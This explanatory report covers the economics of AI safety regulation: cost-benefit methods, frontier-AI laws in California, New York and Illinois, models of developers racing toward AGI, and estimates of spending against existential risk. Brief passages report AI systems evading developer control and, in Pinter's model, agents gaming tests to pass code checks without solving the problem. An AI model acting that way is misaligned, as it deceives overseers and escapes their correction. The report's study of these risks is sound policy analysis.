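# The economics of AI safety rules: how the costs and benefits of testing, audits and standards are assessed

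## What do economists count when they assess an AI safety rule?

AI safety rules are legal duties on the companies that build AI systems, meant to make serious accidents and misuse less likely. A rule may require a developer to publish its safety plans, test a model before releasing it, or let an outside auditor inspect its work. The rules in this report mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which lawmakers often define by the amount of computing used to train them. Economists assess such rules with cost-benefit analysis, which compares everything society gains from a rule with everything it gives up, in money where possible. Governments have used the same method for decades on car safety, drinking water and air pollution, where the numbers are more certain than they are for AI.

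The usual economic case for a rule starts from an externality, a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on others and that the price does not reflect. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to turn patients away. The developer may be embarrassed, but the hospital and its patients bear the loss. The subscription price did not reflect that loss, because the developer charged the criminal the same as everyone else.

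### Putting harm into money

Nobody knows whether a disaster will happen, so economists use expected harm, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 1% chance of a $10 billion loss is an expected harm of $100 million.

American frontier AI laws show how large a harm legislators have in mind. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

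To express deaths in dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. It doesn't put a price on any particular person's life, despite its name. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, which is roughly the American figure. At that value, 50 deaths come to $500 million, half the law's threshold for property damage. Legislators presumably chose both thresholds as round numbers without doing this calculation, but it is necessary for valuing the law's benefits.

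Economists also account for when costs and benefits occur. They use a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. A $1 billion loss ten years from now counts as about $744 million today at 3% a year and about $508 million at 7%, the rates US agencies used for many years. If the loss is fifty years away, the figures drop to about $228 million and $34 million. The choice of rate makes little difference for an accident that might happen in the next two or three years, but it can determine whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs when the harm would fall on later generations.

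### What would have happened anyway

Economists compare a rule with a baseline, which is what would happen without it, and count only the differences as costs or benefits. California's legislature noted in the opening findings of SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. If a company wrote its framework before the law, neither the cost of writing it nor the safety it brings counts as an effect of the law.

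The baseline, meaning what companies would do without the rule, can also change. In early December, the broadcaster CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that companies in a voluntary accord with the Trump administration had agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among those at the meeting. If the companies keep to this agreement, a legal duty to hire auditors from 2028 will cost less and achieve less than seemed likely a few months ago. Estimating how much less requires a guess about whether the companies would keep paying for auditors without a law.

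A related idea is incremental cost, the extra cost of one version of a rule over the next weaker version. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 records that the bill's backers dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 to address opponents' concerns. Illinois later passed a similar law that included audits. An economist comparing the two would ask whether adding audits to the Illinois law's other requirements prevents enough additional harm to justify their cost. A worthwhile law can easily contain a clause that fails this test, and an assessment of only the law's total costs and benefits would miss it.

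### Adding it up

Put together, the calculation looks like this:

Net benefit = (reduction in probability of harm × size of harm) − compliance cost − delay cost − lost innovation − enforcement cost

A hypothetical country has five frontier developers and requires each to pass an outside test before releasing a model. All the figures here are made up and cover one year.

Suppose the feared accident would kill 1,000 people and destroy $5 billion of property. At $10 million a death, that makes $15 billion. If the rule cuts the probability of the accident from 2% to 1%, the first term is 1% of $15 billion, or $150 million. The size of the harm settles nothing by itself: a rule that leaves the probability at 2% has a first term of zero, however terrible the accident. (Some rules work on the size instead. A duty to report incidents quickly will not prevent the first break-in, but it may limit the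 damage. In that case the first term is simply expected harm without the rule minus expected harm with it.)

Compliance cost is what the companies spend on staff, lawyers, testing and paperwork. If each of the five employs 20 people to work on the tests, at $400,000 per person, they spend $40 million in total. If half of those people would have been doing the same work without the rule, the rule adds $20 million.

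Delay cost is the benefit people lose because a model reaches them later. If the test holds back a model by ten days, and that model is worth $2 million a day more to its users than the one they already have, the loss is $20 million. An estimate that compares the new model with having no AI at all, rather than with the older model, will be far too high. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Fenwick lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) warn that a 30-day federal review of new models could delay access to new capabilities for companies that use frontier models but do not build them.

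Lost innovation covers the products and companies that never appear because of the rule. If the rule creates a 10% chance that a sixth developer stays out of the market, and that developer would have brought its users $300 million of benefits, the expected loss is $30 million. This is the hardest cost to observe because there are no records of the companies people decided not to start. California's lawmakers were concerned about it. They wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they put the heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

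Enforcement cost is public spending on inspectors, investigators and courts. Fifty officials at $200,000 each would cost $10 million. New York has begun to spend on enforcement; its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a developer's filing fee pays the officials' salaries, the economist counts the salaries but not the fee, to avoid counting the same cost twice. A fine transfers money from a company to the treasury, so the economist counts only the lawyers' time as a cost.

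The invented rule therefore yields $150 million and costs $80 million, a net benefit of $70 million a year. If it lowered the probability of the accident only to 1.5%, the benefit would fall to $75 million and the rule would lose $5 million a year. Because a difference of half a percentage point can turn a net benefit into a net loss, analysts who distrust their probabilities often use break-even analysis to calculate how much risk a rule must remove to pay for itself.

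When economists assess a rule, they count the benefits of AI that it delays as costs and the risks of AI that it reduces as benefits. SB 53's findings list both the benefits of AI, including advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, and its risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. If a new model would help doctors save ten lives a month, then holding it back for a month costs $100 million, with each life valued at $10 million, the same figure used for the lives the rule protects. A person can consistently believe that AI is both enormously valuable and enormously dangerous. For that person, the costs and benefits of a rule are both large, and its merit depends on how much risk it removes for each week of delay.

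The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would write a similar comparison into law. Its benchmark is enough risk mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and magnitude of both. This is a weaker test than the one economists use, which compares the cost of each additional safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Under the bill's test, a model with $100 billion of expected benefits and $60 billion of expected harm would pass even if its developer had refused to install a $1 million safeguard that would have halved the harm.

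### The kinds of rule, and where they stand in December 2026

Disclosure rules require developers to publish information but leave the decisions to them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly disclosure rules. They require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

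In a third-party audit, an outsider checks whether the developer meets its duties. Illinois was the first state to require one for frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor checks compliance with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

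The three state laws share a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. The New York dates below come from Davis Polk (2026), and the reporting deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the statutes.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | March 2026 (final version) | July 2026 |
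| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Mandatory evaluation means that the law requires tests of the model itself. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the serious risks they find. These duties have applied since August 2025, although the EU has postponed a separate set of duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. The Act also relies on technical standards, which are agreed specifications of how to build, test or manage something. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply. California may move the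 same way, but so far it has only recommendations. In November 2026, a panel that Governor Gavin Newsom convened recommended that the state set safety and security standards and have independent auditors test models, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Approval before release is the strictest kind of rule, because a model stays off the market until an authority agrees. No American statute requires it for frontier models. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary review instead. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, and the order expressly rules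 out mandatory licensing. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had finalized the details in August but kept them from the public.

Later events cast doubt on the word "voluntary". Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, about two weeks after the order, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company withdrew both from the public worldwide until the Commerce Department relented at the end of the month. A legal technology firm sued the government over the harm to its developers in Canada. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Whatever its legal label, an economist would count everything developers do differently because of the order and the threat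 behind it, including the time they spend waiting.

Liability makes developers pay for harm they have already caused. The three state laws add little here, since only attorneys general can enforce them and victims cannot sue under them, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) explains. Other law may still apply. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. SB 813, a California law of September 2026, lets developers choose to have a state-credentialed organization verify their work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that such an audit can help reduce their legal exposure.

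A tax would charge developers for risk in advance, ideally charging more for more dangerous models. None of the laws described here does this. The closest proposal is another recommendation from Newsom's panel, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, which would fund public computing. It is an odd way to discourage risk, because it makes audits more expensive without charging developers more for dangerous models.

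The FRONTIER Act would combine several of these approaches at the federal level. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. That is much harder to judge than whether a company followed its own plan. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

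The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on the same matters, so the baseline for assessing it includes the three state laws. Sparing developers three sets of paperwork would count as a benefit, and any protection lost from a stricter state law would count as a cost. The bill went to committee on 23 July 2026, and its limit on state rules may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, perhaps without Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced it with her. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

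## Why might AI developers spend too little on safety without rules?

A company that acts only for its owners keeps spending on safety as long as each extra dollar saves the owners at least a dollar. That alone produces a good deal of safety work, because accidents cost developers money too. The economic case for rules is that safety spending saves the owners less than it saves society. If a criminal uses a model to harm a hospital, for example, the hospital bears the loss. Economists disagree mainly about how wide this gap is and whether competition widens it.

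### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

Courts can reduce this underspending by making developers compensate their victims. A company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would treat the victims' losses as its own. But a company can't pay more than it has, and its shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. Once an accident has bankrupted a developer, further damage therefore costs its owners nothing. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

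Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and the developer is worth $20 billion. The developer could spend $500 million on a safety program that cuts the probability of the accident from 2% to 1%. The program would lower expected harm by 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is twice its cost. But the owners can lose only their $20 billion, so the program is worth 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, to them, and they turn it down. Only a developer worth at least $50 billion would run it.

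Developers have even less incentive to take precautions that limit damage. If another program would halve the harm to $50 billion, the owners would gain nothing, because the accident would bankrupt them either way.

A company worth $1 trillion could pay for the $100 billion accident, so it would have good reason to run the first program. But at $10 million a death, 100,000 deaths would cost as much as the company is worth, and a million deaths would cost ten times that. The judgment-proof problem is therefore worst for small developers and for the largest catastrophes.

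Reputation, by contrast, gives developers a reason to spend more on safety. Businesses want a model that doesn't delete their files or leak their data, and they can switch to another developer. If the $500 million program also prevented everyday failures that would have cost the developer $400 million in lost customers, the owners would gain $600 million and would run it without any law. Markets can supply this kind of safety as long as customers can see the failures. Developers have less reason to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because such a test wins few customers. Fear of a ruined reputation also adds no incentive to prevent the catastrophe itself, because the owners would already lose the whole company.

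Developers also don't receive all the benefit they create, which can make them too slow to release a model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a developer that pays for only part of the harm from an unsafe release and keeps only part of the benefit from a safe one. In this model, a developer without competitors releases at the right time if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does equals the ratio of its users' gain to its profit. The developer in the example above pays for $20 billion of harm and does not pay for the other $80 billion, so it would release at the right time if users gained $4 for every $1 of profit. It would still turn down the safety program, because it would bear the entire $500 million cost and receive a fifth of the benefit.

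### The race to build AGI

Companies may also cut safety work to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before their competitors if the first to get there wins an enormous prize. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks.

Economists have studied research races since the patent-race models of the late 1970s. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong and colleagues modelled AI development as such a race. In their model, as described in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), several teams give up safety for speed, the first success ends the race, and the winner's safety choice determines the risk of disaster. The model also includes "enmity", a team's dislike of seeing a rival win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this idea and notes that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, perhaps because a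 disaster would damage the wider economy.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) extends this argument to how the number of firms and the size of their budgets change the outcome. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the probability of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

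A simplified race with invented numbers illustrates why firms might spend too little on safety. The winner gets $100 billion if there is no disaster. A disaster costs every firm $50 billion, whoever caused it. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. The probability of disaster equals the share of its resources that the winner put into speed, so 30% spent on speed means a 30% chance of disaster. Firms discount the future at 10% a year, and each chooses the split between speed and safety that is best for itself, given what the others do.

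Adding firms makes this race more dangerous because it raises each firm's return on speed relative to safety. A firm benefits from its safety work only if it wins. With one equal rival, a firm that increases its speed by 10% raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%, a proportional gain of about 5%. With seven equal rivals, the same increase raises its chance from 12.5% to 13.6%, a gain of almost 9%. Every firm therefore moves resources from safety to speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same shift even when the industry's total resources stay fixed and more firms divide them.

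The table shows the simplified race at two budgets. With the small budget, a firm working alone and spending everything on speed would take 20 years on average to reach AGI. With the large budget, which is ten times bigger, the same firm would take two years on average.

| Number of firms | Risk of disaster, small budgets | Risk of disaster, large budgets | What AGI's arrival is worth to each firm on average, small budgets |
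|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 28% | +$18.1 billion |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | $0 |
| 8 | 35% | 37% | −$9.5 billion |

In this race, each firm expects to gain when someone reaches AGI if there are fewer than four firms, and to lose if there are more than four. This critical number here equals two plus the prize divided by each firm's loss from a disaster, so it would fall to three if a disaster cost each firm $100 billion instead of $50 billion.

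Eight firms may each have reason to race toward something they expect to lose from. Each has a one-in-eight chance of winning and a 65% chance that the result is safe, so its expected prize is about $8.1 billion. Its expected loss from disaster is $17.6 billion. But a firm that dropped out would give up the $8.1 billion and still face nearly all of the $17.6 billion, because the other seven would carry on. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda likewise explains that a catastrophe harms firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model and calls these conditions the "suicide region".

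Bigger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk when the number of firms is below the critical number and raise it when the number is above. Moving resources from speed to safety delays AGI, and the delay is shorter for a firm with more resources. Two firms that look forward to AGI see the delay as a drawback of safety. A bigger budget shortens it, so they choose more safety, and the risk falls from 32% to 28%. Eight firms that dread AGI see the delay as one benefit of safety, so a bigger budget makes safety less attractive to them, and the risk rises from 35% to 37%.

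This matters for policy because many proposals would limit developers' access to computing power. In the simplified race, such a limit makes a race among eight firms safer but a race between two more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances, as can a firm that credibly commits to going slowly, because its rivals should then slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may ask for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to keep up.

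Recommending consolidation on the basis of a model is risky. Consolidation would leave customers with fewer suppliers and probably higher prices, and the largest developers would want it even if they cared nothing about safety.

### Which assumptions drive the race

Polborn, one of the same economists, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms in an earlier model, published in a 2025 paper. In that model, two rivals are generally the most dangerous number when the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Each firm decides how loosely to restrict its technology, and the loosest firm sets the risk for everyone, whoever wins the prize. The benefit to a firm of loosening its restrictions a little is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of firms. This fraction is 0.25 for two firms and about 0.11 for eight. A firm with looser restrictions than its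 rivals therefore gains less from them in a crowded market, but it still exposes itself to the whole increase in risk.

The two models disagree because they assume different paths to disaster. In the simplified race, the winner's precautions matter most, which fits the danger that the first company to build AGI loses control of it. Polborn's model, where the least careful company matters most, better fits the danger that a terrorist uses whichever AI system has the weakest safeguards. Regulators worry about both dangers, so they can't tell from these models alone whether a merger between two developers would make the public safer.

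Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much of the hurry comes from the prize and how much from the shared danger. Each lab chooses how much computing to devote to making its models more capable, while its safety effort stays fixed. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger, which Gan measures as a fall in cumulative hazard, the risk of catastrophe added up over time. The required fall is:

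N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the labs have at stake. With three labs and Gan's values, the first part is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a month of delay must remove about 8.3% to be worthwhile. Under a common rule that maximized the labs' joint profit, 0.25% would be enough, because all the labs would slow down together and none would lose its place.

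| Three labs in Gan's model | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Labs race | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but the prize still rewards speed | 33% |
| The prize no longer rewards speed, but each lab counts only its share of the danger | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 6% |

If the 33% figure is right, making labs answer for the danger they add would greatly reduce the risk but still leave a dangerous race. Requiring every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing would lower the racing risk only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would respond by putting all their remaining computing into capability research. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

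These percentages are illustrative, so the comparison between the rows is more useful than any single figure. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that racing labs choose the research share he has assumed. The model's common rule also cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing, and it is hard to imagine any industry accepting that.

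That comparison depends heavily on the first developer to arrive getting most of the reward. If a lead were half as decisive, the racing risk in Gan's model would be 49% instead of 75%. Polborn finds that if an advantage is decisive enough, every firm abandons restraint, even when it values winning far less than avoiding catastrophe.

Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI will be. Choi and colleagues list reasons to expect a large advantage: users' data improves the leader's models, better models speed up research on the next ones, and customers find it hard to switch once an assistant knows their habits. But customers can move to a better model that arrives later, and rivals may copy a discovery within months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about countries, argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing assume. If so, the race is a weaker argument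 for rules, though the judgment-proof problem remains.

### The part of the risk that prices leave out

Investors lose money in disasters, so financial markets might push developers toward caution. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines how far prices can do this. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models companies that hand computing capacity to AI agents, programs that carry out work on their own. Each agent pursues the company's profit but also a score its owner does not care about, such as one for passing a test of its code without solving the underlying problem. The agent therefore diverts some capacity from useful work.

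When agents divert computing from useful work, this reduces the company's output, and prices reflect that loss. Prices also discourage diversion. When agents do less useful work, companies want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful computing becomes more profitable. Because profit is part of the agent's objective, this strengthens its incentive to return to useful work.

Diversion across the whole economy also raises the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. Investors consider how much they would lose in such a disaster, but not how their own investment changes its probability.

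Imagine 1,000 identical companies, each of which would lose $200 million in a disaster that has a 1% probability. An investor values each company $2 million lower because of the expected loss, so the market has priced the danger. Now one company installs more AI capacity, raising the probability by 0.002 percentage points. The expected loss to all the companies together rises by $4 million, but the company's own expected loss rises by only $4,000. The other $3,996,000 falls on companies that had no say in the decision. (In Pinter's model each company is so small that it ignores even its own share.)

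The common loss also makes prices less effective at steering the agent toward useful work. A disaster would destroy business income but not the agent's test score, so a higher risk makes useful work less rewarding relative to pursuing the score. In Pinter's basic numerical example, companies install about 16% more AI capacity than would be best for people because they ignore these effects on risk and wages.

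Pinter's results don't all favor restricting AI. In a model with two industries, expanding AI in one can make the other's product scarcer and more valuable, which draws agents in that other industry back to useful work. In one example, a small charge on AI capacity in the first industry raises human welfare, while a similar charge in the second lowers it. Extra spending on checking agents' work doesn't always help, because it can raise wages and make useful work less profitable. In the one-industry model, though, moving a little money from new capacity into checking does help.

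The size of the problem is uncertain. Pinter asked four language models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, with a yearly probability of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. At those values, the feedback from shared risk adds very little diversion. Two of the more pessimistic scenarios gave probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Because the inputs are guesses by AI models, the results are better for exploring the theory than for measuring the danger. Pinter leaves for future work whether customers could put pressure on developers by switching to models that divert less.

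### When rivals hold back without a rule

The risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the industry, and developers' profits with it, can sometimes restrain them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does, rather than competing for a single prize.

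When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Faster progress in safety research and more patient firms also favor restraint.

"High" here means high compared with the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about losing their own income, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about losses to society. Regulators' concern is that firms may ignore those losses. A 1% risk might be too small to make two profitable companies slow down but far too large for the public, for the same reason that the owners in the first example turned down the safety program.

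Companies can also be too cautious. Choi and colleagues find that when two firms' models are likely to share the same flaws and private testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to release first and reveal any problems. If both wait, the public loses the benefits of a worthwhile release. In their model, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. At still higher probabilities, both firms hold back, as they would if they were coordinating.

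Restraint also depends on how quickly firms can see that a rival has stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use this exchange to introduce a second model, in which two firms decide when to stop developing for good. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, and both know that the other is rational, neither continues past the point where a firm would stop if it were the only one left. If they find out too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

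Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. If each thinks its rival is probably too reckless ever to stop, both race until disaster. With more trust, both could stop at once. Better monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can backfire at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that can develop a model in secret before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to stop cooperating. A rule requiring developers to disclose their internal models could therefore slow a race without setting any limit on the speed of development.

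## How much is it worth paying to reduce the risk of catastrophe?

Even if developers spend too little on safety, a government still has to decide how much would be enough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) addresses that question for the worst case, an AI disaster that kills everyone. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, has since gone on leave to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI developer, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. A friend of his notes in the newsletter Platypus Economics that the paper dates from March 2025, before the move.

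Jones starts by valuing a statistical life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about $85,000. But the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, so it makes sense to spread it out. Over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP, and over 10 years to about 12%. These figures are for removing the entire 1% risk with certainty, and they include nothing for future generations.

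The response to Covid-19 suggests that people do make sacrifices of this size. Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people worked, travelled and shopped less in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. That was about $3,400 a person, while avoiding a 0.3% risk of death would be worth $30,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, Jones assumed a slightly deadlier virus and found that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. Many AI experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% or higher.

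Jones admits that the comparison is loose. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. People could also see the danger, because hospitals were filling up.

### How the model works

The simple arithmetic leaves out how much risk the money would actually remove. Jones adds this with a model of one average person, who divides income between ordinary consumption and safety. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses the safety spending that makes this sum as large as possible:

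u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Income is y, spending on safety is x, and the remainder, c, is consumption, which brings well-being u(c). The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises, and the chance of survival is 1 − δ(x). V is the well-being a survivor can expect from the rest of life, and β reduces it slightly because it comes later.

At the best level of spending, one more dollar for safety adds exactly as much well-being as the dollar of consumption it replaces:

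u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Here u′(c) is the well-being from one more dollar of consumption, and −δ′(x) is the fall in the probability of extinction from one more dollar of safety spending. Jones rearranges the condition to give the share of income, s, that should go to safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk, δ, falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life, v, is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which Jones considers cautious values, η × δ × v is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income on safety.

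For a fuller answer, the model needs a rule for how the risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, and φ is the largest share of it that spending could remove. N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending, and α is how effective that spending is. The last term shrinks as spending grows, with each dollar removing a little less risk than the one before. Jones sets α using ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on reducing it. The formula is αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ), where T is the length of the period in years.

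In the baseline, the risk of catastrophe, δ₀, is 1%. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part. As Jones put it in slides for an August 2025 talk, this cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would cut it only to 0.625%.

The well-being function is u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where c is consumption. The constant ū reflects the value of being alive, and θ, which Jones sets at 2, determines how quickly the value of an extra dollar of consumption falls as people consume more. When θ is 2, people who had given up half their consumption would value another dollar of it four times as much as before. Because consumption becomes more valuable as people give it up, spending nearly everything on safety would not be optimal in the model.

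### What the paper recommends

The table gives Jones's results. Each row after the baseline changes one assumption.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
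| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share of GDP to spend on safety doesn't always rise as the spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed. The share also falls if a year's GDP would remove only 20%, because the spending then achieves too little for its cost. The last row adds a future generation as large as today's population and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

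Sometimes the best amount is zero. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the expected value of the lives that money could save, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, a survivor's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption by the end of the decade, so WTP is 120 × 1% × ½ = 0.6. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the left-hand side would be 0.6, and society should spend nothing. Society should also spend nothing if the risk without spending is 0.1% instead of 1%, which gives 0.3.

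Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. For example, the share of the risk that could be removed ranged from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million.

| Version | Average of the best shares | Runs where the best amount is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk between 0 and 2%, only people alive now count | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
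| Same risk, one future generation also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk between 0 and 10%, only people alive now count | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The averages are hard to use as advice because a government has to choose one budget without knowing which run resembles the real world. The average of the budgets that are best in each run is not generally the best single budget.

### Why these shares look too high

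The model's results also conflict with the arithmetic at the start of the paper. In the baseline, people spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which comes to about $134,000 each if GDP is $85,000 a person. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person, or about a quarter of what they spend.

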